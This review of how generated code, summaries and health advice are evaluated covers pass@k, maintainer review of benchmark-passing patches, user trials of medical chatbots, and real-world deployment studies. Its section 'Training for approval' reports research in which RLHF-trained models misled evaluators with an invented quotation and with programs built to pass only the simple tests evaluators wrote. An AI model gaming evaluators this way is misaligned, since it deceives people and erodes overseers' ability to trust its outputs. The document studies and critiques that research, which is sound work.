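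"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" (Chen et al., 2021) computed the BLEU score of each Codex solution against the reference solution and plotted the scores of correct and incorrect solutions separately. The two distributions overlapped heavily on the four randomly chosen problems shown, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. The paper concluded that a higher BLEU score may not mean that more programs work. The plots don't measure how weak the relationship is, but later studies do.

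### pass@k

Chen and colleagues scored generators with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes all of a problem's tests, averaged over the problems. The obvious way to measure it is to generate $k$ programs per problem and check whether any pass, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number $n$ (they used 200), counted the $c$ programs that passed, and computed

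$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of } \left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all sets of $k$ programs in which every program fails. Suppose a generator writes five programs for a problem and two pass. There are ten ways to pick two programs, and in three of those both fail, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.7.

A tempting shortcut is to treat 2/5 as the generator's chance of success and compute $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. This method is biased. If the generator's real chance of success is 0.4, the true pass@2 is 0.64, but over many batches of five programs the shortcut would average only 0.59. The estimator would average exactly 0.64, because every set of $k$ programs from the batch is a fair sample of $k$ attempts. Chen and colleagues prove this by averaging the fraction over all possible values of $c$. The main step relies on the identity

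$$\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{k} = \binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{c}$$

Both sides count the ways to choose $c$ programs that pass and a separate set of $k$ that fail. If $p$ is the true chance of success, the identity reduces the average to $(1-p)^k$ times the total probability of all possible outcomes of the other $n-k$ attempts. That total is 1, so the average is $(1-p)^k$, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail.

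Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. For a smaller version of Codex, the best temperature rose from 0.2 with one attempt to 0.8 with 100. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, which is useful when the tests can discard the failures. BLIP similarly gained from sampling varied captions and filtering out the bad ones.

However, pass@100 assumes that tests are available to identify a working program among the 100 attempts. By this measure, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 77.5% of the problems. It solved 44.5% when the program with the highest average token probability was chosen instead, and 37.7% with a single random attempt.

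### CodeBLEU and programmers' grades

*CodeBLEU* (2020) adapts BLEU to programs by giving extra weight to the programming language's keywords and comparing the programs' grammatical structure and the way values pass between variables. Its scores agreed with human scores better than BLEU's did on all three tasks in the original paper. These additions would hardly help with the faulty `total` function, though, because its structure and flow of values are the same as the reference's.

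In *Out of the BLEU* (2022), Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues had programmers grade Python solutions to 472 short Stack Overflow tasks on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). The table rescales these grades to 0–100. TranX is a code generator older than Codex, and chrF is a metric that compares sequences of characters.

| Generator | BLEU | CodeBLEU | chrF | Programmers' grade |
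|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.4 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 8.7 |
| TranX | 28.6 | 33.0 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| TranX, more training data | 31.5 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| The same, choosing among several outputs | 33.1 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 33.0 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.9 |

Codex and the best version of TranX had the same BLEU score, but programmers graded Codex 20 points higher. Codex had the highest CodeBLEU score. The other four generators had CodeBLEU scores within 3.4 points of one another, although programmers' grades for them ranged from 9 to 40.

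Five generators are too few to show how large a difference in scores must be to be meaningful. Evtikhiev and colleagues therefore made about 80 artificial ones by replacing 1% to 30% of a generator's solutions with better or worse ones. In pairwise comparisons of these, BLEU scores conflicted with the programmers' judgements about 18% of the time, CodeBLEU scores 17% and chrF scores 8%. They recommend against relying on any of the metrics on this dataset when two generators' scores differ by less than five points. On a second dataset with longer programs, CodeBLEU scores conflicted with the programmers' judgements 63% of the time, but that dataset had only two real generators, which were of similar quality.

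BLEU also gives credit to useless programs. One task was to join the strings "a", "b" and "c" into one. The baseline generator wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which doesn't join anything but still scored 48. As Evtikhiev and colleagues point out, a generator that always produced code like this could have the same average as one that wrote perfect code half the time and scored zero the other half.

### Overlap metrics against test results

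BLEU and CodeBLEU also predict test results poorly. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) reports their correlations with test results on HumanEval problems in four programming languages. Depending on the language and the type of correlation, these ranged from 0.11 to 0.48 for BLEU and from 0.18 to 0.50 for CodeBLEU. On other data, correlations with programmers' preferences were somewhat higher, at 0.37 to 0.60 for BLEU and 0.35 to 0.54 for CodeBLEU. In a similar experiment, *ICE-Score* (2023), which proposes using a language model as the grader, found that CodeBLEU's correlation with test results averaged 0.25 (Kendall) and 0.30 (Spearman). According to *CodeScore* (2023), CodeBLEU works less well as programs get longer.

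In *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023), the researchers tuned their prompts, then checked whether 100 randomly chosen programs per task did the same thing as the references. Only 31 of the programs written from English descriptions did, compared with 59 of those translated from C# to Java.

Most newer metrics are designed to predict test results. *MATCH* (2025) trains a model on whether programs passed their tests, and the resulting metric agrees with test results better than earlier metrics do. Such a metric is useful where nobody has written tests, but it can't be more valid than the tests it was trained to predict.

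Evtikhiev and colleagues also defend overlap metrics on the grounds that a program can fail every test and still be nearly right. Their example is a request to remove the `None` values from a dictionary. One answer rebuilds the dictionary without empty values, but an extra closing parenthesis stops it from running, and it would also wrongly drop zeros. Another answer lists all the values. Both fail, but a programmer could repair the first much faster. For someone who plans to edit the code, the time needed to fix it is a better measure than whether it passes.

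### Patches that pass the tests but need more work

Much of the code that agents now write goes into existing projects, where people have to read it and change it later. A programmer proposes a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers review it and either merge it or ask for changes. Benchmarks simplify this process. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and it counts an agent's patch (its set of changes) as correct if it passes tests based on the human solution.

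Two studies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the difference between passing tests and being ready to merge. In *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent passed the human-written tests, which it could not see, in 38% of attempts. Researchers read 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge.

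| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing core functionality | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Only four patches passed, so each counts for 25 percentage points and the second column is only a rough guide. But apart from core functionality, the problems were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a maintainer. The reviewers, who weren't the projects' maintainers, made this estimate by comparing the patches with the human solutions.

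### What maintainers accepted

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

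The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24 points lower than test scores, compared with 35 points lower before it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

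METR's error margin leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches. By a rough calculation from the published figures, this uncertainty alone could put the gap between 18 and 30 points, which is large even at the low end.

The maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests mainly because the patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, broke other code, or did not fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but maintainers accepted only slightly more of Opus 4's patches. Many of its extra passing patches had poor code quality.

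METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Other conditions put them at a disadvantage. Each agent had one attempt, while human programmers can revise after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks.

Test scores could also be too low if the tests rejected good patches. To check, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

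METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this weak evidence. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. One reply, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, argues that the acceptance rates alone look closer to a flat line than a rising one. The study includes five models, none from 2026, which is too few to settle whether acceptance is rising.

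### Weak tests and strict tests

SWE-Bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench, has errors that inflate some scores and lower others. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified, which had leaked into models' training data, with SWE-Bench Pro. Pass rates on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

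AI agents supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers, five per task, found 249. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular way of implementing a feature, so working code failed. Others checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete code passed. The engineers named this second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. The tests that were too strict probably arose because programmers write tests for a pull request to check one particular change, not every valid solution.

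Weak tests can also misrank agents. *PatchBench* (2026) tests agents on repairing security flaws. Its narrow check is whether the program still crashes on the input that first exposed the flaw. A patch could pass this check by blocking only that input. On average, 83.1% of patches pass it, but agents solve only 45.3% of the tasks when the benchmark also checks that the flaw is gone and the program still does its job. Four agents were almost tied on the narrow check, at 96.2% to 98.1%, but solved between 42.3% and 59.2% of the tasks.

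### Better tests and maintainers' criteria

One response is to test more of what maintainers care about. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark of 150 tasks with more than 20 open-source maintainers, as Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe. The maintainers decide which faults would block a merge, and a patch with any of these scores zero. Otherwise the score depends on further criteria such as style and readability. The grading combines several methods:

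- ordinary tests, which a language model adapts if a valid solution uses different function names;
- automatic limits on which files a patch may change and how much;
- running the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail;
- review by a language model for qualities such as readability.

In one task, agents had to create a single function for all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same, so a test that checks only the output can't detect this. But if someone later changes where warnings go, that warning's lines will end up in different places.

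When Lu and colleagues published FrontierCode in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores don't show how many points were lost to poor quality and how many to code that doesn't work. Cognition reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, meaning that FrontierCode accepts far fewer bad solutions, but this is the company's own analysis. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online, and Cognition's leaderboard now shows version 2.0.

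### Models as reviewers

Language models could do more of the reviewing. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tests a model that judges how well a program combines two programmers' conflicting edits. On 292 human-labelled cases, the model accepted no bad results but only 64.6% of the good ones. The number it accepts is therefore a lower limit on the number of good results. The model compares each result with the developer's own solution, so, like a reference-based metric, it may reject good solutions that look different.

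Agreement figures also depend on the judge. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI code review, uses a model to grade the reviews and reports agreement of 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a different judge model, the figure was 0.62.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. Its most direct evidence is the rise in SWE-bench scores from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. Maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed those same tests, so the rise, though real, is poor evidence that people can stop reading the code. The paper also cites agents' reviewing ability and developers' productivity, which are more relevant to its claim.

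Human reviewers also miss problems. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studies pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Only one in nine included a test of speed, and in most merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code. FrontierCode's check on agents' tests would catch such tests. Whether a pull request is merged also depends on more than its code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), a study of 8,106 pull requests by five agents, links rejection to failing tests and incomplete fixes, but also to timing and how a project organises its work.

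*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) proposes a way to score an agent's code without relying on reviewers' opinions. After a project accepts the code, other agents carry out later tasks on it, and the score is the change in their performance. The code is thus interpreted by the next programmer to work on it, though in this benchmark that programmer is also a model.

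## Summaries and health advice used by people

A program can interpret code or a caption in seconds, but people are the main readers of summaries and health advice. Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and their results sometimes contradict both automatic scores and tests in which a model stands in for the reader.

### The same summaries in three tasks

In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) had people use news summaries for three tasks: answering questions about an article, choosing topic labels for it, and rating from 1 to 4 how similar two articles were.

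The summaries came from eight systems, all from 2022 or earlier. Four of them (BART, Pegasus, BRIO and T0) had extra training on news articles paired with human summaries. T5 is a general text model whose training included some summarisation, and GPT-3 worked from a prompt alone. The other two copy sentences from the article. Lead-n takes the opening sentences, and LexRank takes the sentences most similar to the others. Pu and colleagues kept all the summaries to a similar length so no system could do better just by writing more.

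Each task used 100 articles or pairs of articles in ten versions: the full text, a human summary and the eight generated summaries. For the first task, the researchers wrote four questions per article from the human summary and another four from the full text. Ten graduate students who spoke English well as a second language did the tasks, and a second group of ten answered the questions written from the full text. Each student read ten texts from every source and never saw two versions of the same article. A website recorded their answers and how long they took.

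The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, the percentage of correct labelling decisions, and the Spearman correlation between the students' similarity ratings and those in the dataset.

| Text | Questions from the human summary (%) | Questions from the full text (%) | Labels (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 32.3 | 50.5 | 88.3 | 0.62 |
| Human summary | 54.0 | 27.3 | 91.3 | 0.71 |
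| BRIO | 23.5 | 30.8 | 90.0 | 0.70 |
| Pegasus | 21.0 | 28.3 | 89.0 | 0.60 |
| T0 | 18.8 | 26.0 | 88.6 | 0.71 |
| Lead-n | 16.0 | 24.8 | 87.7 | 0.45 |
| BART | 24.0 | 23.3 | 89.6 | 0.61 |
| T5 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 87.9 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 90.4 | 0.67 |
| LexRank | 9.0 | 15.0 | 90.0 | 0.53 |

People who read summaries instead of full articles needed about 60% less time to answer questions and choose labels, and 42% less to judge similarity. They chose labels about as well as readers of the full articles. Pu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in an article can even hinder labeling, since people tended to give longer texts more labels.

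With generated summaries, the students correctly answered 24% of the questions written from the full text, less than half the share they got right with the article. They took less than half the time, so they gave about the same number of correct answers per minute (0.64 against 0.57). Pu and colleagues conclude that the time saved is worth the overall loss in accuracy. That conclusion is reasonable for someone skimming the news, but not for someone who needs a particular fact.

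GPT-3 did best of the eight systems on labels and second worst on questions. In one example, an article reports that a pensioner died soon after his wife. GPT-3's summary refers to him only as a man, while BRIO's gives his name, his age and the dates when he went missing and when the police found him. A reader can choose a topic from either summary but needs BRIO's to answer a question about a date.

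### Why the metrics worked for questions

Pu and colleagues also scored the summaries with 14 automatic metrics, most of which compare a summary with the human-written one. They correlated each system's average score with how well people did using its summaries. The table gives the Pearson correlations for five metrics. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and embedding average compares the averages of the two texts' word vectors.

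| Metric | Questions from the full text | Labels | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Embedding average | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| BLEU | 0.83 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| CIDEr | 0.82 | 0.12 | −0.03 |

All 14 metrics had correlations of at least 0.82 with correct answers to these questions. Human news summaries are full of names, dates and numbers, so a system whose summaries share more words with them usually gives readers more of the facts that questions ask about. The correlations were also high for the questions written from the human summaries, but the metrics had an unfair advantage there because those summaries were also the reference texts.

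A reader needs little information to choose a topic label for a document. Once the summary makes the topic clear, more overlap with the human summary doesn't help, so a metric that keeps rewarding overlap stops predicting how useful the summary is. ROUGE measures overlap for every task, but overlap matters only for some of them. It therefore makes little sense to call ROUGE valid for summaries in general without saying what the summaries are for.

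The poor results on labels may also simply reflect how little the systems differed. The published percentages are consistent with 1,100 yes-or-no decisions per system (11 labels for each of 100 articles). If all eight systems were equally good and these decisions were independent, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.7 percentage points between the best and the worst. The actual gap was 2.6 points, so there may have been almost nothing for a metric to predict. The similarity task did separate the systems, but with only eight systems the correlations are rough estimates. ROUGE-1's correlation of 0.48, for example, has a 95% interval of about −0.34 to 0.89. The agreement on questions is therefore better established than the disagreement on the other two tasks.

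As in machine translation, the metrics did much worse on single summaries than on whole systems. Only one person used each summary in each task, so some of this gap comes from noise in the human results.

*COSMIC* (2024) tries to evaluate summaries without choosing a task. It estimates the mutual information between an article and its summary, which limits how well anyone can do a task using the summary instead of the article. The metric predicted performance on later tasks well and was competitive with ROUGE and BERTScore. But two summaries can contain the same amount of information about different things. For example, one might give a name and two dates, while the other gives a general account of what happened. Choosing between them requires knowing what readers want, which the metric doesn't measure.

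The high correlations for questions may not carry over to current systems either. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, points out that language models now write some texts at least as well as people, and that comparing a text with a human reference makes no sense if one expects the text to be better.

### Health questions from real people

In that study, everyone who received a given summary read the same words. With a chatbot, the text depends on what the reader types. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this matters for health advice.

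Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. Participants imagined they were the patient in a scenario, chose an action and named the conditions they had considered. Each person did at most two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

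Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full scenario and the same questions, with no person involved. All the figures are percentages.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Person names one afterwards | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
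| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Person chooses the right action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

The models alone were very good at naming conditions but only moderately good at choosing an action. People using the models did worse than the models alone. The control group's odds of successfully naming conditions were 1.76 times those of people using the models, and the groups did not differ significantly in choosing an action.

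Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message described only part of the problem. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would ask about the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

The chatbots' replies were also hard to use. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbots told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

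### Simulated patients

Recruiting 1,298 people for every new model would be expensive, so developers often have a language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues also tried this, in 300 conversations. They gave a model the scenario, had it talk to one of the three chatbots, and asked it the same questions.

The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both much more often than real people did. They chose the right action about as often as the chatbots alone (56.3%), so this test captured very little of the difficulty chatbots have in talking to a person.

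The simulation scored too high and was also poor at ranking the scenarios by difficulty. A correct ranking could still have made it useful. When a scenario was 10 points easier for the simulated patients, real people's score for choosing the right action was only 2 to 3 points higher. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions were unrelated. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, they chose the right action either all ten times or never.

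One likely reason is that a model playing a patient has medical knowledge of its own, so it is better than a real patient at reporting the symptoms that matter and recognising a good suggestion. Similarly, a language model answering questions about a caption may compensate for flaws that would confuse a person.

Exam questions were no better at predicting the results. On 236 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, about the same conditions, the models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

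The participants were not ill or frightened, and they knew that nothing depended on their answers. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks. They are unsure whether this would help users or only widen the gap between the medical knowledge in a model and what users learn from it. They recommend testing with real users before public release, and Reiter adds that testing with patients who have their own health problems would be even better.

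According to Advisory Board (2026), a health-care research firm, OpenAI responded to a critical study of ChatGPT Health, its chatbot for health questions, by saying that the study did not reflect typical use, since people are supposed to ask follow-up questions and give more context. That objection is fair for a test without a conversation, but the people in Bean and colleagues' trial could send as many messages as they liked, and many still left out important symptoms. John Mafi, a physician at UCLA Health, called for controlled trials before companies release such products.

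### Training for approval

Many developers train models on how much people like an answer instead of what they manage to do with it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If people tend to approve of answers that merely sound right, this training can raise approval without making more answers correct.

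Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models. One model received a question about a long story with two possible answers, and argued for the answer it chose. Thirty-five evaluators, with the story in front of them, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, during which they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for right decisions.

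The evaluators interpret the text themselves, so their error rate is an extrinsic measure, while their approval is only a score. The table shows their error rate and approval before and after training. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgements of this task.

| | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors (%) | Wrong outputs they accepted (%) |
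|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong in 58.5% of choices between two answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

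In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about scientific publishing with an invented quotation full of economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. After training, the model wrote incorrect programs that passed every test an evaluator thought of. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions.

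### What later checks found

The errors are real, but an unusual training setup may have caused them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the published code cut off each story after 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't reward it, so persuasive writing was almost the only thing left to learn.

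Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer base model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but the change of model or prompt also affected the results.

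Wen and colleagues reply, in *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, that many developers shorten texts to save computation. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is partly convincing, because a person rating a chatbot's answer often can't check it. But the 2024 paper presents its setup as standard practice and does not mention either restriction, so its figures are poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people.

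In the rerun, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether evaluators would have accepted fewer wrong answers from the retrained model. They also did no new training on the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

Even so, the human results do measure these particular models, and they show that approval can rise while the decisions people base on a text get worse. Chandna and colleagues' results suggest this is less likely when whoever gives the reward has enough information to tell a right answer from a wrong one. People who followed route instructions and rated them had a similar problem, since they could mark down only the mistakes they noticed.

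### Measuring effects in real use

Researchers made up the tasks in all these experiments. Reiter (2025), in *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, argues that language researchers should also put systems into normal use and measure whether they change the outcomes people care about. Three common ways to do this differ mainly in how they establish what would have happened without the system.

Around 2000, Reiter and colleagues ran a randomised controlled trial of a program that wrote personalised letters to smokers. They assigned 2,553 smokers by chance to get a personalised letter, a standard letter, or a note thanking them for taking part, so the groups differed only randomly in everything except what they received. Six months later, they asked who had quit and checked the answers with a saliva test. The standard letter had the highest quitting rate, though the difference was not statistically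 significant. Ratings of the letters' wording could hardly have shown how the letters affected quitting.

An A/B test applies the same idea to website visitors. In a 2016 study that Reiter describes, Russell and Gillespie randomly showed 88,106 shoppers product reviews translated by either a general system or one customised for the site. The share of visitors who bought something was 8.7% higher with the customised system. Such tests need many visitors because the effects are small. If 3% of visitors normally buy something, the improvement means about 115 extra buyers among 44,000 visitors, and chance alone would often produce a difference of 50.

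A before-and-after study compares the same people's results before and after they start using a system. An organisation that already records the outcome can do this without a special experiment, but other changes over the same period, such as in staff or workload, can distort the comparison.

These designs measure average effects well but are poor at detecting rare harm. Reiter notes that a medical system is unacceptable if it is harmful in 0.1% of cases, even if the other 99.9% are good. At that rate, a trial group of 600 conversations would have about a 55% chance of containing no harmful ones.

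Studies of systems in real use are rare in language research. Reiter searched 105,850 papers in the field's main archive for terms such as "A/B test" and "deployed", and found 45 (0.04%) with figures from real use. A closer reading of a group of industry papers showed that the search found only six of ten such studies. Correcting for this gives about 0.07%, and Reiter's best estimate is 0.1%. Of the 45 studies, 37 were A/B tests and one was a clinical trial. Only 14 described the results in moderate detail. Researchers usually need a partner willing to deploy the system, which takes time and money. The field is also used to comparing systems on a shared test set, which real users don't provide.

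*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) is a recent exception. Its agent drafts statements of how a scholar's medical research has benefited people, and staff used the agent in their normal reporting work. The researchers recorded how long staff spent reviewing each scholar's results and what they had to do with each finding, then built a filter to remove the errors that need no human judgement.

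Moramarco's 2024 doctoral thesis, which Reiter describes, compares software that summarises medical consultations for patients' records with writing the summaries by hand. In an earlier experiment, Moramarco and colleagues had timed doctors as they corrected summaries of mock consultations with actors. For the thesis, Moramarco measured how long 20 clinicians took to write summaries of real consultations, then how long they took to correct generated ones over seven months of normal work. Correcting was 9% faster than writing. This would save less than three minutes a day for a doctor who spends half an hour a day on these notes, and Reiter doubts that it would pay for the software. The corrected summaries also had slightly fewer mistakes, but Moramarco compared only 20 of each kind, too few to rule out chance.
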